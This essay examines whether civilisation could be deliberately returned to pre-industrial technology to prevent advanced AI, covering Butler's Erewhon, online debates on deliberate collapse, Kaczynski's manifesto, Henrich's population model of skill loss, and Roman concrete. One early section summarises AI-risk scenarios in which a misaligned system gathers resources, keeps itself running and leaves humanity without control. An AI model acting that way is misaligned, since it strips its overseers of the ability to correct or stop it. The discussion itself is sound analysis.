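# Technological Reversion: Whether a Civilisation Can Be Returned to Pre-Industrial Technology and Kept There

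## The proposal and the four claims it rests on

Technological reversion is the deliberate return of a whole society to a much earlier level of technology. In the debate on artificial intelligence (AI), the proposal is to return to pre-industrial technology. People would give up modern machines and the knowledge of how to make them, so that dangerous inventions, especially advanced AI, would arrive much later or never. The question is whether a civilisation could go back that far and stay there, and whether it would be right to try even if it could.

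Almost nobody who works on AI safety proposes technological reversion. The idea appears in fiction, satire and forum posts, and in serious discussion it mainly serves as an extreme case to compare with milder ways of slowing AI down. It is still worth examining because some people think advanced AI has a fair chance of killing everyone, and for them it is not obvious what sacrifice would be too great to prevent that.

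### Butler's letter and the country without machines

The idea is older than computers. On 13 June 1863, the *Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by Samuel Butler titled *Darwin among the Machines*. Butler, an English sheep farmer who had not yet become a novelist, asked what sort of creature would succeed humanity as master of the earth. He answered that it would be the machines people were building. Darwin's *Origin of Species* had been published about four years earlier.

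He argued by analogy with living things. Machines had advanced quickly from the simple lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, while animals and plants had changed slowly. Plants had developed out of the mineral world and animals had followed plants; now a mechanical kingdom was forming. Usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes living things. People also kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, which would one day do for machines what intellect has done for humans. Machines could not yet reproduce without human help, but they already helped to make other machines, and every day more people spent their working lives tending them. He concluded that machine supremacy was only a matter of time.

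Butler predicted that people would live under the machines as horses and dogs live under people. He thought people would probably be better off than in their present wild state, since the machines would need them for feeding, repairs and reproduction. He still called for war to the death against the machines, and urged well-wishers of the species to destroy every one and go back at once to "the primeval condition of the race". If anyone called this impossible, he replied that the impossibility proved the mischief was already done, because people were already slaves and content to be. This argument is weak because it treats the main practical difficulty as further proof of the danger, so no outcome could count against the thesis. But Butler was right that the more machines people have, the less able they are to do without them.

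Butler took that difficulty more seriously in *Erewhon* (1872), the novel that grew out of the letter. It describes a remote country where a scholar once wrote a book to prove that machines would supplant the human race and come to surpass animals in vitality as much as animals surpass plants. He persuaded the Erewhonians, who destroyed every kind of machine that had come into use within the previous 271 years and banned further invention. Their law treats inventing like having typhus, which it counts among the worst crimes.

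The figure of 271 years was reached by haggling, which Gillott (2011) retraces in *Death by Mangle*, a short study of the episode. The treatise's writer at first wants every machine destroyed. He then concedes that humanity would die out within six weeks of losing them all, and agrees with his opponents to destroy only the more recent ones. The parties argue for several years over a kind of mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen commonly used. They finally rule it dangerous, and the 271-year limit is just long enough to include it. Gillott connects the mangle with the Victorian Poor Law, because poor families could keep out of the workhouse by taking in washing. The passage also shows more simply that once total removal proves suicidal, somebody has to choose a cutoff, and the nature of machines does not determine where it should be.

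A later chapter, *The Colleges of Unreason—Continued* in the Standard Ebooks edition, describes how the abolition of machines plunged the country into the deepest misery and provoked a reaction that nearly succeeded. Machinists and anti-machinists fought a civil war for many years, which by Erewhonian tradition halved the population. The anti-machinists won with the help of machines, as their professors insisted that they use every known improvement in the art of war, and the struggle produced several new weapons. Afterwards the victors wrecked the more complicated machines and burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics.

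Some three centuries after the revolution, when nobody sane wanted the forbidden inventions back, antiquaries began to search for fragments and hidden machines, and wrote countless treatises on what each had been for. Butler's traveller walks through a museum of rusted steam engines, displayed as curiosities rather than for instruction. By the time of his visit, the Erewhonians had recovered much of the knowledge, and only custom and law kept the machines away. In the sequel, *Erewhon Revisited* (Butler, 1901), he returns twenty years later to find the laws against machinery repealed for small reasons. The Queen had set her heart on a watch, and the King expected freer use of machinery to bring more money into his exchequer. Workmen from an iron and steel works now march through the streets with a banner in praise of science.

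Butler's account is fiction, so it is not evidence about real societies. He also did not offer the machine chapters as a programme. In his preface to the second edition, he denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He did, however, consider where to draw the line, what losses a ban would bring, what would be left afterwards and how the ban might be repealed. Most later versions of the proposal omit at least two of these.

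### The present fear, and why some people want delay

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) gives Butler's worry a modern and more exact form. It uses the term AGI for a system that combines autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people, and argues that this combination would let digital systems replace people wholesale. A superintelligent system might work hundreds of times faster than a person and hold enormous quantities of information in working memory, and such systems could replace companies, nations or civilisation as a whole.

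Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. It can fail without the system hating anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a system with a badly specified objective might gather resources or keep itself running simply because both help with almost any task. They distinguish three ways things could go permanently wrong: every human could die; humanity could survive but lose for good the capacity for a viable civilised future; or people could live on, perhaps comfortably, with no meaningful influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic way of regaining it. They also warn against treating any of these as an established forecast, since many of the scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

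Sienicki and Sienicki define the capability-control gap as C minus K, where C is what AI systems can do that matters in the world, and K is the combined capacity of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever C grows faster than K. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, and they say the formula is shorthand, but it shows why some people want a delay. They hope to hold C still while K catches up.

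Reversion fits this picture badly, or at least oddly. A halt to AI development leaves in place the researchers, computers and institutions that make up K, whereas a return to pre-industrial life would reduce C to zero and eliminate most of K.

### Two modern statements

The best-known recent call to abolish technology is an April Fool's Day joke, *Shutting down AI is not enough. We need to destroy all technology*, which Matthew Barnett (2023) posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate on AI risk takes place. It parodies an essay published in *TIME* magazine a few days earlier, in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models. Yudkowsky argued that a proposed six-month pause was too little, and Barnett says the same of the moratorium in nearly the same words.

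Barnett instead proposes ending all human technology, including sharpened stones and hand axes. Everyone would then have to forget how to make fire. A limit on calories would tighten over the generations, in case natural selection kept making people more intelligent, and someone would have to count the gazelles each tribe catches. He might let people keep the knowledge that germs cause disease, but would drop even that exception at the first complication. His serious argument is that any exception raises the probability that people will rebuild civilisation within the next few millennia and start training large models again. A partial reversion may therefore not be enough to prevent AI permanently.

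Some commenters jokingly extended the argument. One wanted a lifeless planet, since life might produce intelligence again, and another asked for the destruction of the universe. If only the chance of catastrophe counts, and there is no limit on what one may destroy to reduce it, even these proposals would be justified. A commenter called Portia made the same objection seriously. She found it alarming to accept large, certain damage every time in order to avoid a horror of low or unknown probability.

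A supporter of the moratorium can reply that he does consider what would be lost, and that ending large training runs would sacrifice far less than ending farming. That seems right, and it means that the case for any delay depends on an estimate of what the delay would sacrifice as well as on the size of the danger.

*Collapse Might Not Be Desirable*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous Dzoldzaya, is harder to classify because its tone is half ironic, though its reasoning is meant to be followed. Dzoldzaya asks whether someone who expects AI to end badly should want civilisation to collapse, and concludes that deliberately causing a collapse is "probably (60%) not a good idea". The post argues that an attempt might kill everybody, leave the worst government standing, or leave survivors angrier and more willing to build AI as a weapon. People who now prefer small families might never rebuild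 the population, and a failed attempt would disgrace the cause behind it. Dzoldzaya also gives a moral reason, which is that inflicting extreme suffering on the whole world should be avoided if there is any other way.

Dzoldzaya set out the underlying comparison in the discussion below the post, using three probabilities. The first, *a*, is the risk of an existential catastrophe this century, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The second, *b*, is the chance that humanity never recovers from a collapse. The third, *c*, is the chance that a recovered society would reach modernity better organised than ours to handle its dangers. If *a* is greater than *b*, and *c* is greater than one half, then collapse seems desirable on a longtermist view (one that places most value in the far future).

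The conclusion does not follow from those conditions, because they leave out how dangerous AI would be for the recovered society. Without an estimate of that danger, nobody can say whether collapse and recovery would lower the total risk. The recovered society might well be better organised than ours and still fail when it develops AI. The comparison also leaves out the people who die in the collapse. Their deaths could be included only as a separate harm, and the longtermist premise makes almost any such harm look small.

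The first commenter to object knew of nobody who held the view the post argued against. Dzoldzaya agreed that no posts argued for collapse, but said the target was a thought that many people have and do not voice. Another commenter found 60 per cent far too low, estimating that of a thousand imagined worlds in which somebody deliberately causes a collapse, perhaps five turn out well. Dzoldzaya replied that the 60 per cent applied to a hypothetical movement, not a lone individual, and disputed the estimate of five in a thousand for worlds where a collapse has already happened and rebuilding is still possible.

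A third objection was the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each take a drastic step alone, the one who does will tend to be the one who most overestimates its benefits, so such steps happen more often than they should. Dzoldzaya suggested that this might instead be a "benediction", where one actor rightly breaks a race that everyone else is too caught up in to stop. This assumes that the lone actor has judged correctly, which the curse gives us reason to doubt.

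### What counts as reversion

Barnett's post drew jokes but also one fair complaint, that he had never defined what it means to destroy all technology. Reversion means the deliberate return of a whole society to a stated level of technology. Where AI is the worry, it must in effect cover the world, since any remaining industrial country could develop AI by itself. At the pre-industrial level, people farm, forge iron, sail ships and grind corn with wind and water, but they have no engines, electricity, synthetic fertiliser or computers, and no working knowledge of how to make them. Barnett's parody and Butler's letter both go well below that level, while Erewhon, with its 271-year rule, comes closer to it.

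A pause halts the development of one technology while the rest of industrial society carries on, as with the moratorium on training runs proposed in Yudkowsky's essay. A pause can be very long. Sterri and Skjelbred examine strategies for a lasting ban on advanced AI, and see substantial problems with a proposal to use AI accidents as warning shots to win support for it. Even a permanent ban is not reversion, and those who want one often want other technology to advance faster. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, advises a society that fears losing progress to build more nuclear power plants and let biochemists run more experiments on human health.

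Collapse is a large, lasting and usually unplanned loss of a society's organisation, production and population. The end of the western Roman Empire is the standard example. A collapse has no target level, and people commonly start to rebuild as soon as they can. Dzoldzaya's post discusses deliberate collapse, a borderline case of reversion. Such a collapse is planned, like reversion, but the post treats recovery as the desired result, whereas a strict reversionist would want to prevent it.

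Stagnation means that technology stays roughly where it is, so people keep what they already have, such as tractors and antibiotics. H.F., a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, described a world in which humans remain the dominant technological species for more than about 10,000 years, AGI never arrives or is banned, and narrow AI hardly advances. In January 2024, after discussion with readers, H.F. added a note withdrawing the idea because permanently stalling technological progress no longer seemed realistic, and even a long pause on AI alone seemed doubtful.

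Relinquishment is the decision not to pursue particular technologies because they are too dangerous. The word comes from Bill Joy (2000), a founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, in *Why the future doesn't need us*, a *Wired* article on robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. In a news report on the website of IATP, an American policy institute, he defines it as limiting the development of such technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the United States government's decision to abandon biological weapons. Because it limits knowledge, his proposal is closer to reversion than a pause is, but reversion would go further and require people to forget what they already know. Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable and that the proper response was ethical guidelines and responsible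 oversight.

Reversion has one advantage over a pause on AI, though it might seem hopeless to attempt. If Kurzweil is right about single technologies, governments that cannot stop one line of research will hardly stop all of industry. But a ban on AI leaves the chip factories, power stations and engineers in place, and somebody has to watch them for as long as the ban lasts. A pre-industrial world would have none of these to watch. Any case for reversion has to show that this advantage is real and justifies giving up industry.

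### The four claims

Stated in full, the case consists of four claims, and all of them have to be true.

1. Removal is possible. People could take modern technology out of use throughout the world, and the knowledge needed to make it would go as well. The deliberate destruction of that knowledge, as distinct from the machines, is called erasure. The Erewhonians attempted both and managed the first much better than the second.

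2. The result lasts. Once at the pre-industrial level, the world stays there for a very long time, although somebody in every generation would have something to gain from a better pump or a cheaper way to make steel.

3. The delay lowers the risk from AI. Either advanced AI never comes, or it comes so much later, and to a society so much better prepared, that the total chance of catastrophe is smaller than it would have been without the detour. A second development of AI by a civilisation that has lost and rebuilt its technology is a rerun, and it carries dangers of its own.

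4. The gain outweighs the cost. The reduction in risk is large enough to justify what people would lose, including the lives of all those whom a pre-industrial world could not feed.

How hard each claim is to defend depends on the purpose of the reversion. If the aim is to prevent AI from ever existing, the third claim is close to trivial, because AI that doesn't exist poses no danger. But the second claim then has to hold for as long as there are people, and a single kingdom that founded iron in ten thousand years would make it false. If the aim is only to develop AI later, when people are wiser, the second claim becomes easier to defend and the third much harder, because a wait of several centuries achieves nothing unless people get better at alignment during it, without computers.

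The first two claims also make the fourth harder to defend. More thorough removal of technology would presumably last longer, but it would also kill more people. Sienicki and Sienicki define existential catastrophe to include the permanent loss of humanity's capacity for a viable civilised future, even if humans survive. They add that a recovered civilisation need not have today's technologies, so a pre-industrial world does not automatically count as such a loss. But anyone who wants that world to last for ever has to explain why it would not be one of the outcomes the proposal was meant to prevent.

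## How a society loses a technology

In Samuel Butler's novel Erewhon, people got rid of their machines by wrecking them and burning the books that explained them. Real societies have more often lost technology unintentionally. Sometimes the organisation that kept a technology working breaks down, and sometimes too few people learn a skill for the group to maintain it. A society would have to go through one of these processes to lose modern technology for good, because people who still know how to build machines can replace the ones that are destroyed.

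### Loss of organisation

Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician, gave the best-known account of the first process in 1995. He had killed three people in a bombing campaign that began in 1978, and he wanted to bring down industrial society. Signing himself FC, he threatened to kill again unless a newspaper printed his manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (FC, 1995), and the *Washington Post* printed it that September. In *20 Years Later*, a study of the manifesto's rhetoric, Brett Barnett treats it as an attempt to rouse like-minded environmental extremists. The passage on lost technology fits that reading. Possible recruits might think a revolution pointless if technology never goes backwards, so Kaczynski set out to show that it sometimes does. His motive is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't determine whether he was right.

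In *Two Kinds Of Technology* (paragraphs 207–212 of his manifesto), Kaczynski distinguishes small-scale technology, which small communities can use without outside help, from organisation-dependent technology, which works only while a large social organisation supports it. He wrote that organisation-dependent technology goes backwards when the organisation collapses, but he knew of no significant case of small-scale technology doing so. His example was Rome, where village craftsmen could still build water wheels after the empire fell, but the aqueducts decayed.

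Kaczynski's modern example was the refrigerator. A handful of local craftsmen could hardly build one without factory-made parts or a modern machine shop. If they did, they would need electricity, so they would have to dam a stream and build a generator. The generator would need a lot of copper wire, which is very hard to make without modern machinery, and they would still have to find a gas suitable for refrigeration. It would be easier to build an icehouse or dry the food. Kaczynski thought that most technology developed since the Industrial Revolution depends on other industrial technology in this way, so a thorough breakdown would remove it quickly. After a generation or so, he argued, rebuilding would take centuries, because people need tools to make the tools that make other tools.

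Kaczynski's example of the refrigerator shows that a technology can go out of use while the knowledge behind it is intact. A refrigeration engineer who survived the breakdown and remembered everything would still be unable to make a refrigerator. But Kaczynski treats the loss of use and the loss of knowledge as nearly the same event. Use ends when the supplies stop, perhaps within weeks, while knowledge lasts until the people who have it die without having taught anyone, which takes decades. If trade recovers in the meantime, the refrigerators come back. His phrase "a generation or so" roughly marks the point where the loss of use becomes a loss of knowledge. He gives no evidence for that length of time, or for his assumption that surviving technical books would be few and scattered.

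The distinction is also a matter of degree. Even a smith who works by Roman methods needs iron, and many villages have no ore. Recent discoveries also don't always require more organisation than old ones. Matthew Barnett's parody treats it as doubtful whether people should keep the knowledge that germs cause disease, which is recent, but anyone with a pot and a fire can use it to boil water. A breakdown of industry would remove power stations much more reliably than ideas of this sort. Kaczynski's two categories work best as the ends of a scale that measures how many people in how many places must keep cooperating for a technology to work.

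He was less sure how long the loss would last. He wrote that Europe, the Islamic world, India and the Far East were about equally advanced in the late Middle Ages, and that nobody knows why only Europe became dynamic. From this he inferred that industrial development needs special conditions. On whether society would eventually develop towards industry again, he answered "Maybe", and he saw no use in worrying about it because nobody can predict or control events 500 or 1,000 years ahead. This uncertainty mattered little to his aim of ending the industrial society of his own day, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants reversion in order to prevent AI for ever.

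Small-scale technology can go backwards, although Kaczynski claimed it does not. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) discusses a 1912 paper by the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers on the disappearance of useful arts in Oceania. The people of the Torres Islands, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the time Rivers did his fieldwork, they had only crude bamboo catamarans, which were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the island group. People in the neighbouring Banks Islands lost the craft of canoe-building entirely, then slowly recovered part of it. Neither place was short of timber, and it is hard to argue that islanders do not need good canoes. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is too thin to establish a cause. But a canoe needs no supply network larger than an island, so a failure of large-scale organisation cannot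 explain the loss.

### Loss of learners

Henrich, an anthropologist then at Emory University, proposed a cause and modelled it mathematically. Suppose that N people learn a skill such as making nets. Each person has a skill level z, and the group's average is z̄. In each generation, all the learners try to copy the most skilled person they can find.

Learners copy their teacher imperfectly. Most end up worse than the teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment. Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The most common result, at the curve's peak, is below the teacher's skill by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to copy. The curve's width, β, measures how much the learners' attempts differ from one another, so it is small if they all make the same mistakes.

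The change in average skill from one generation to the next then has two parts:

1. Learners gain by copying the best person instead of an average one. Among N people whose skills follow a Gumbel distribution of width β, the best is above the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm.

2. Learners lose because copies tend to be worse than the original. The average copy falls short of the teacher by α − βε, where ε is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The term βε appears because the long upper tail pulls the average above the peak.

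Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the equation of the model:

Δz̄ = −α + β(ε + ln N)

Average skill rises in every generation if the right-hand side is positive and falls if it is negative. A wide spread of attempts helps, even though much of the spread consists of mistakes, because the next generation copies only the best attempt. A lucky attempt therefore raises the standard for everybody, while the bad ones do no lasting harm.

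The critical population is the one at which gain and loss cancel out. Setting Δz̄ to zero gives ln N = α/β − ε, and therefore:

N* = exp(α/β − ε)

A skill with α/β = 7 needs a little over 615 learners to sustain it (N* = e^6.423), and one with α/β = 9 needs about 4,550. Each increase of 1 in α/β multiplies N* by e, about 2.7, so a skill that is only somewhat harder to copy needs a much larger group.

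Suppose that 5,000 people learn both of these skills and that an event then cuts their number to 1,000. The harder skill, which had been improving by about 0.09β per generation, now declines by about 1.5β per generation. The easier skill keeps improving, but its gain per generation falls from about 2.1β to about 0.5β. The same loss of people can therefore make one craft decline while another in the same community improves, even though nobody has become less intelligent or less willing to learn.

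The exact shape of the curve matters little. Henrich repeated the calculation with a logistic distribution and found the same pattern. *Demography*, a textbook chapter that rebuilds the model as a computer simulation, also attributes the result to a smaller pool of learners, which produces fewer exceptionally skilled people, so the level of skill drops over time.

Under the equation alone, a group below N* would go on losing skill without limit. Henrich supposes that people switch to simpler tools that are easier to copy, such as a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one, and that skill settles at a lower level. This assumption is reasonable, but it is not part of the equation, and his critics later attacked it.

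### Tasmania and the Polar Inuit

Henrich built the model to explain the loss of technology in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and the rising sea cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians used about two dozen kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, fishing nets and sewn bark canoes.

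To apply the equation, Henrich had to estimate N, the number of learners. He started with 4,000 Tasmanians at contact, left out children, and assumed that men and women learned different crafts, which leaves about 1,000 learners for each craft. Leaving out older people who would no longer take up new practices reduces this to 800. According to the equation, a group of 800 to 1,000 learners can sustain skills with an α/β of up to about 7.3 to 7.5. On the mainland, contact between neighbouring groups would have made the pool of learners much larger.

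The archaeology partly fits. At Rocky Cape, a site on the north coast, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one 7,000 years ago and by fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones had disappeared by about 3,800 years ago, and the Tasmanians whom Europeans met found the idea of eating fish disgusting. Stone tools meanwhile became somewhat finer, as one would expect of an easier skill. One archaeologist disputes the fishing evidence and thinks the early fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals. Henrich replies that his argument does not depend on fishing, since a coastal people who never fished would be just as puzzling.

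Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians made sensible choices for a cold coast, where seals and seabirds were better food than fish. Henrich compares them with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder place. The Ona and Yahgan hunted seals too, and they also used bows, barbed spears, nets, sewn clothing and durable canoes. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept up contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to attribute all the differences to climate. It does not show that N was the cause, because nobody has measured α and β for any Tasmanian craft, and without those values we cannot use the model to predict which crafts would fail.

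Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, raise a more damaging objection. They say that bone points are the only artefacts the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Bone points are also easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. After giving them up, the Tasmanians still wove baskets and built waterproof shelters and bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. If the model were right, the Tasmanians should have lost these first. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull.

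*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, the reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, argues that bone tools have to be considered together with whatever people used them for. Henrich had already suggested that people used some of them to make warm clothing, a more demanding craft that may have disappeared with the tools. That is possible, but clothing rarely survives in the ground, so the loss of the craft is inferred from the loss of the tools. The reply leaves the rest of the Tasmanian case to a separate paper. So far, Tasmania shows that an isolated people can go without useful tools for thousands of years, but it is much weaker evidence that a shortage of learners was the reason.

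The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a smaller but in some ways clearer case. They stopped making kayaks and bows after a nineteenth-century epidemic, and took both up again when Inuit migrants arrived who still had the skills. They probably had a use for kayaks all along, since they adopted them again as soon as somebody could teach them.

The Polar Inuit's loss of the kayak is closer to what anthropologists call cultural drift, meaning loss by chance in a small population, than to Henrich's model. In the model, skill declines a little in each generation, whereas an epidemic can end a craft at once by killing the few people who practise it before they have trained successors. Henrich doubts that drift alone explains Tasmania, because people there had thousands of years to reinvent what they had lost by accident. The Polar Inuit did not have to reinvent the kayak, because their isolation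 ended and a single group of teachers restored what the epidemic had removed. A lost technology therefore stays lost only if no one elsewhere still has it, or if those who have it never arrive.

### Experiments and their critics

Archaeologists cannot rerun the history of an island, so several teams have tested the idea in the laboratory. Maxime Derex and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2013. Henrich and colleagues, who include Derex, report that groups of different sizes saw demonstrations of how to make two tools, a simple one that earned a low reward and a complex one that earned a high reward but carried a greater risk of failure. Participants could see how well others in their group had done and chose whom to copy.

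Small groups were much more likely than larger ones to switch to the simple tool and permanently lose the ability to make the complex one, even though all the groups had seen the same demonstrations and the complex tool brought higher rewards. The result also supports the step Henrich added to his equation, in which people who can no longer manage a difficult technique settle for an easier one. Participants did not always copy the most successful person, so the effect does not require the perfect choice of teacher assumed in the model.

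Other experiments used knots and jigsaw puzzles, and most of them found that larger groups developed better techniques. One study in 2010 found no effect of group size, which Henrich and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of the task. The obvious weakness of all this work is that laboratory sessions are short and participants have no stake in the skill afterwards. The experiments show that the mechanism can operate among real people, but they can't be used to estimate how many people it takes to keep up ironworking for five hundred years.

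Bell's study in Tonga comes closer to ordinary life. He tracked women who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique and found that their skill did follow a Gumbel distribution. He then estimated α and β, and concluded that losses were quite plausible if the instructors were not skilled enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and later began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum.

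The main theoretical objection concerns whom people copy. Dwight Read criticised the model in 2006, and Henrich answered him the same year. A decade later, Vaesen and colleagues developed the criticism with simulations. If children learn only from a parent, or if everyone copies whatever is most common, skill no longer depends on group size. If people copy at random, skill depends on group size only within a certain range. Vaesen and colleagues also cite field studies in which people in small societies say they learned most of their skills from their parents.

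Henrich had allowed for this in the original paper. If learners copy the best person a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the equation becomes:

Δz̄ = p[−α + β(ε + ln N)]

When p is small, everything happens more slowly, but N* stays the same. The effect of population size disappears only when p is exactly zero. Henrich and colleagues add that people rarely learn only from their parents. The Aka, foragers of central Africa, report learning most things from a parent, but boys also learn from great elephant hunters, and the Aka have taken up the crossbow, which its first users could not have learned about from their parents. People typically learn the basics at home and later copy someone who is clearly better.

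This is a good answer to the claim that parental teaching removes the effect. But the new equation's simple result depends on the assumption that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If parental teaching is also imperfect, more is lost, and the critical population is higher than Henrich's formula gives. The direction of his argument still holds, but the figures of 615 and 4,550 become less dependable.

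Vaesen and colleagues also question whether a decline in skill leads to the loss of a tool. They imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some members to disease, and can then catch only 90. It might keep using the nets because it has fewer people to feed, or it might practise more or trade for food. Henrich and colleagues reply that many tools fail completely when one part is missing. People who forget how to make bowstrings, for example, have no working bows. Both descriptions are true of some technologies, but the reply applies more strongly to complicated machines, which have many parts that all have to work.

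The evidence from comparisons between societies is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two supported the population-size model, one covering ten groups in Oceania and the other 45 small farming and herding societies. The other six did not, and four of those found that tools became more complex only where the environment was riskier. *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology* (Collard, Vaesen and colleagues, 2016), a companion paper, extends the criticism to population-size explanations of the Stone Age record in general.

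Henrich and colleagues answer that most of the negative studies counted the wrong people. The model's N is the number of people who learn from one another, but the studies used head counts of individual Native American groups that traded, intermarried and shared techniques with their neighbours. The head counts also look unreliable. The source behind most of the negative studies agrees with an older census on only one of 15 groups in and around California, and for another it gives 360 people where the census gives 3,900. The complaint is fair, but it also weakens the theory. If nobody knows how many people were learning from one another, negative results do not refute the model and positive results do little to confirm it. The dispute was still open at the end of 2016, when Vaesen and colleagues published another reply, *Reply to Henrich et al*, and called the Tasmanian effect a red herring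 in its subtitle.

### A connected world and a scattered one

Population enters Henrich's equation only through its logarithm, so a very large loss of people can have a small effect if the survivors stay in touch. A billion connected learners could in principle sustain skills up to an α/β of about 21.3. For 100 million, the limit is about 19.0, but splitting them into isolated groups of 1,000 reduces it to 7.5. These calculations take the model far beyond anything tested, and nobody could find and copy the best of a billion people. Still, the figures suggest that isolation would matter much more than the number of deaths.

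The total population also overstates how secure an advanced skill is. Hardly anyone learns to design a jet engine, so N for that skill is the number of people who enter the trade, which is small even in a world of billions. Specialists make up for this in part because they practise far more than a villager who has to master every craft. Vaesen and colleagues name specialisation as a separate reason why large societies have complex technology. But specialists depend on others for food, materials and customers, so a failure of organisation can cause a loss of learners. When a factory closes, its engineers have nothing to practise on and no apprentices, and their tacit knowledge is gone after one working lifetime. People pass on this kind of knowledge in person and cannot fully write it down, and it has proved important even in nuclear weapons work.

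A world of billions would most likely lose modern technology through a long breakdown of supply and trade. Skills that need little organisation would mostly survive, because so many people have them. In a world of small scattered groups, those skills would also be at risk, and technology would fall below the pre-industrial level that a reversionist wants. A group of a few hundred might be unable to keep up ironworking or shipbuilding, and one epidemic could wipe out any skill that only a few members knew.

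A pre-industrial world has to be populous and connected to keep farming, forging iron and sailing ships. Isolation could help reversion last by keeping groups from relearning things from their neighbours, but they would lose these crafts too. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, point out that large populations both resist chance losses and contain more inventors. They also expect population and technology to increase each other where people can multiply freely. The conditions that preserve ploughs and ships would therefore also produce more people able to invent the steam engine again.

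## What was lost after the fall of Rome, and for how long

Kaczynski used Rome as his example of lost technology, as do most people who argue that a society can go backwards. They usually claim that Western Europe lost Roman technology when the empire fell and needed about a thousand years to get it back. The historian Richard Carrier makes this claim in *Ancient Industrial Machinery & Modern Christian Mythology*, a polemical blog post against writers who praise the early Middle Ages. He argues that industry, trade and cities all collapsed, and that the West recovered only in the Renaissance.

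The last western emperor lost his throne in 476. The eastern half of the empire, which historians call the Byzantine Empire, carried on from Constantinople (now Istanbul) until 1453. Some technologies disappeared well before 476, some only from the western provinces, and some became rare without disappearing. Each technology therefore needs its own dates rather than a single figure of a thousand years.

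### Concrete

Roman builders burned limestone to make quicklime, which becomes slaked lime when mixed with water. Ordinary lime mortar hardens by absorbing carbon dioxide from the air, so it will not set under water. If builders add volcanic ash, the lime reacts with silica and alumina in the ash to form a binder that does set under water. Engineers call this mortar hydraulic and the ash pozzolana, after Pozzuoli near Naples. Adding lumps of stone or brick to the mortar makes concrete. According to *The Vitruvian legacy* (Artioli, Secco and Addis, 2019), builders first used mortar to strengthen Roman buildings in the early second century BC, and the oldest surviving concrete building in Rome dates from about 130 BC.

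The Romans also built with concrete in the sea. They shipped about 20,000 tons of volcanic ash some 2,000 kilometres from the Bay of Naples to build King Herod's harbour at Caesarea, in what is now Israel. Robert Hohlfelder, who helped excavate the harbour, describes the work in a chapter of *Harbours of Byzantium* (Ginalis, 2024). He and his colleagues later drilled cores from ancient harbours around the Mediterranean. Six of the harbours they visited had stayed in use into Byzantine times, but they found no marine concrete from after the end of the second century in any of the six. On this evidence, the technology went out of use nearly three hundred years before the last western emperor.

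Hohlfelder does not conclude that anyone forgot the recipe. Archaeologists have examined few Byzantine harbours, and a technology can be missing from the archaeological record because nobody wanted to pay for it. Procopius, a sixth-century writer, describes builders sinking wooden boxes to hold the fill for a breakwater, which was half of the Roman method. When the emperor Anastasius had Caesarea's harbour repaired around 500, the workers probably tipped rubble onto the sunken breakwaters until they stood above the water again. This was the quickest repair, and by then nobody needed the harbour to look grand.

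On land the decline was slower. Artioli and colleagues describe Hagia Sophia, which Justinian built in Constantinople between 532 and 537, as probably the last major Roman building to use poured hydraulic mortar, made with crushed pottery instead of ash. Medieval builders in the West went on using lime mortar, but often burned the lime badly and mixed it with charcoal and clay. They made good mortar mainly for prestigious sites such as the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Crushed-pottery mortar stayed in use, with interruptions, in Italy, Turkey, the Middle East and India, and Bohemian builders used hydraulic mortar for the Charles Bridge in Prague in the fourteenth century. The Russian historian Znachko-Iavorskii examined old concrete all over the world and found examples from Roman times onwards, of very uneven quality, according to a University of Houston page on the history of concrete.

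*Experimental Characterization of Steel and Concrete as Construction Materials*, a review of testing methods, attributes the loss to the end of large building projects, which left builders without regular practice or apprentices. This fits the dates fairly well. Good mortar persisted where rich patrons still commissioned ambitious buildings, and standards fell elsewhere.

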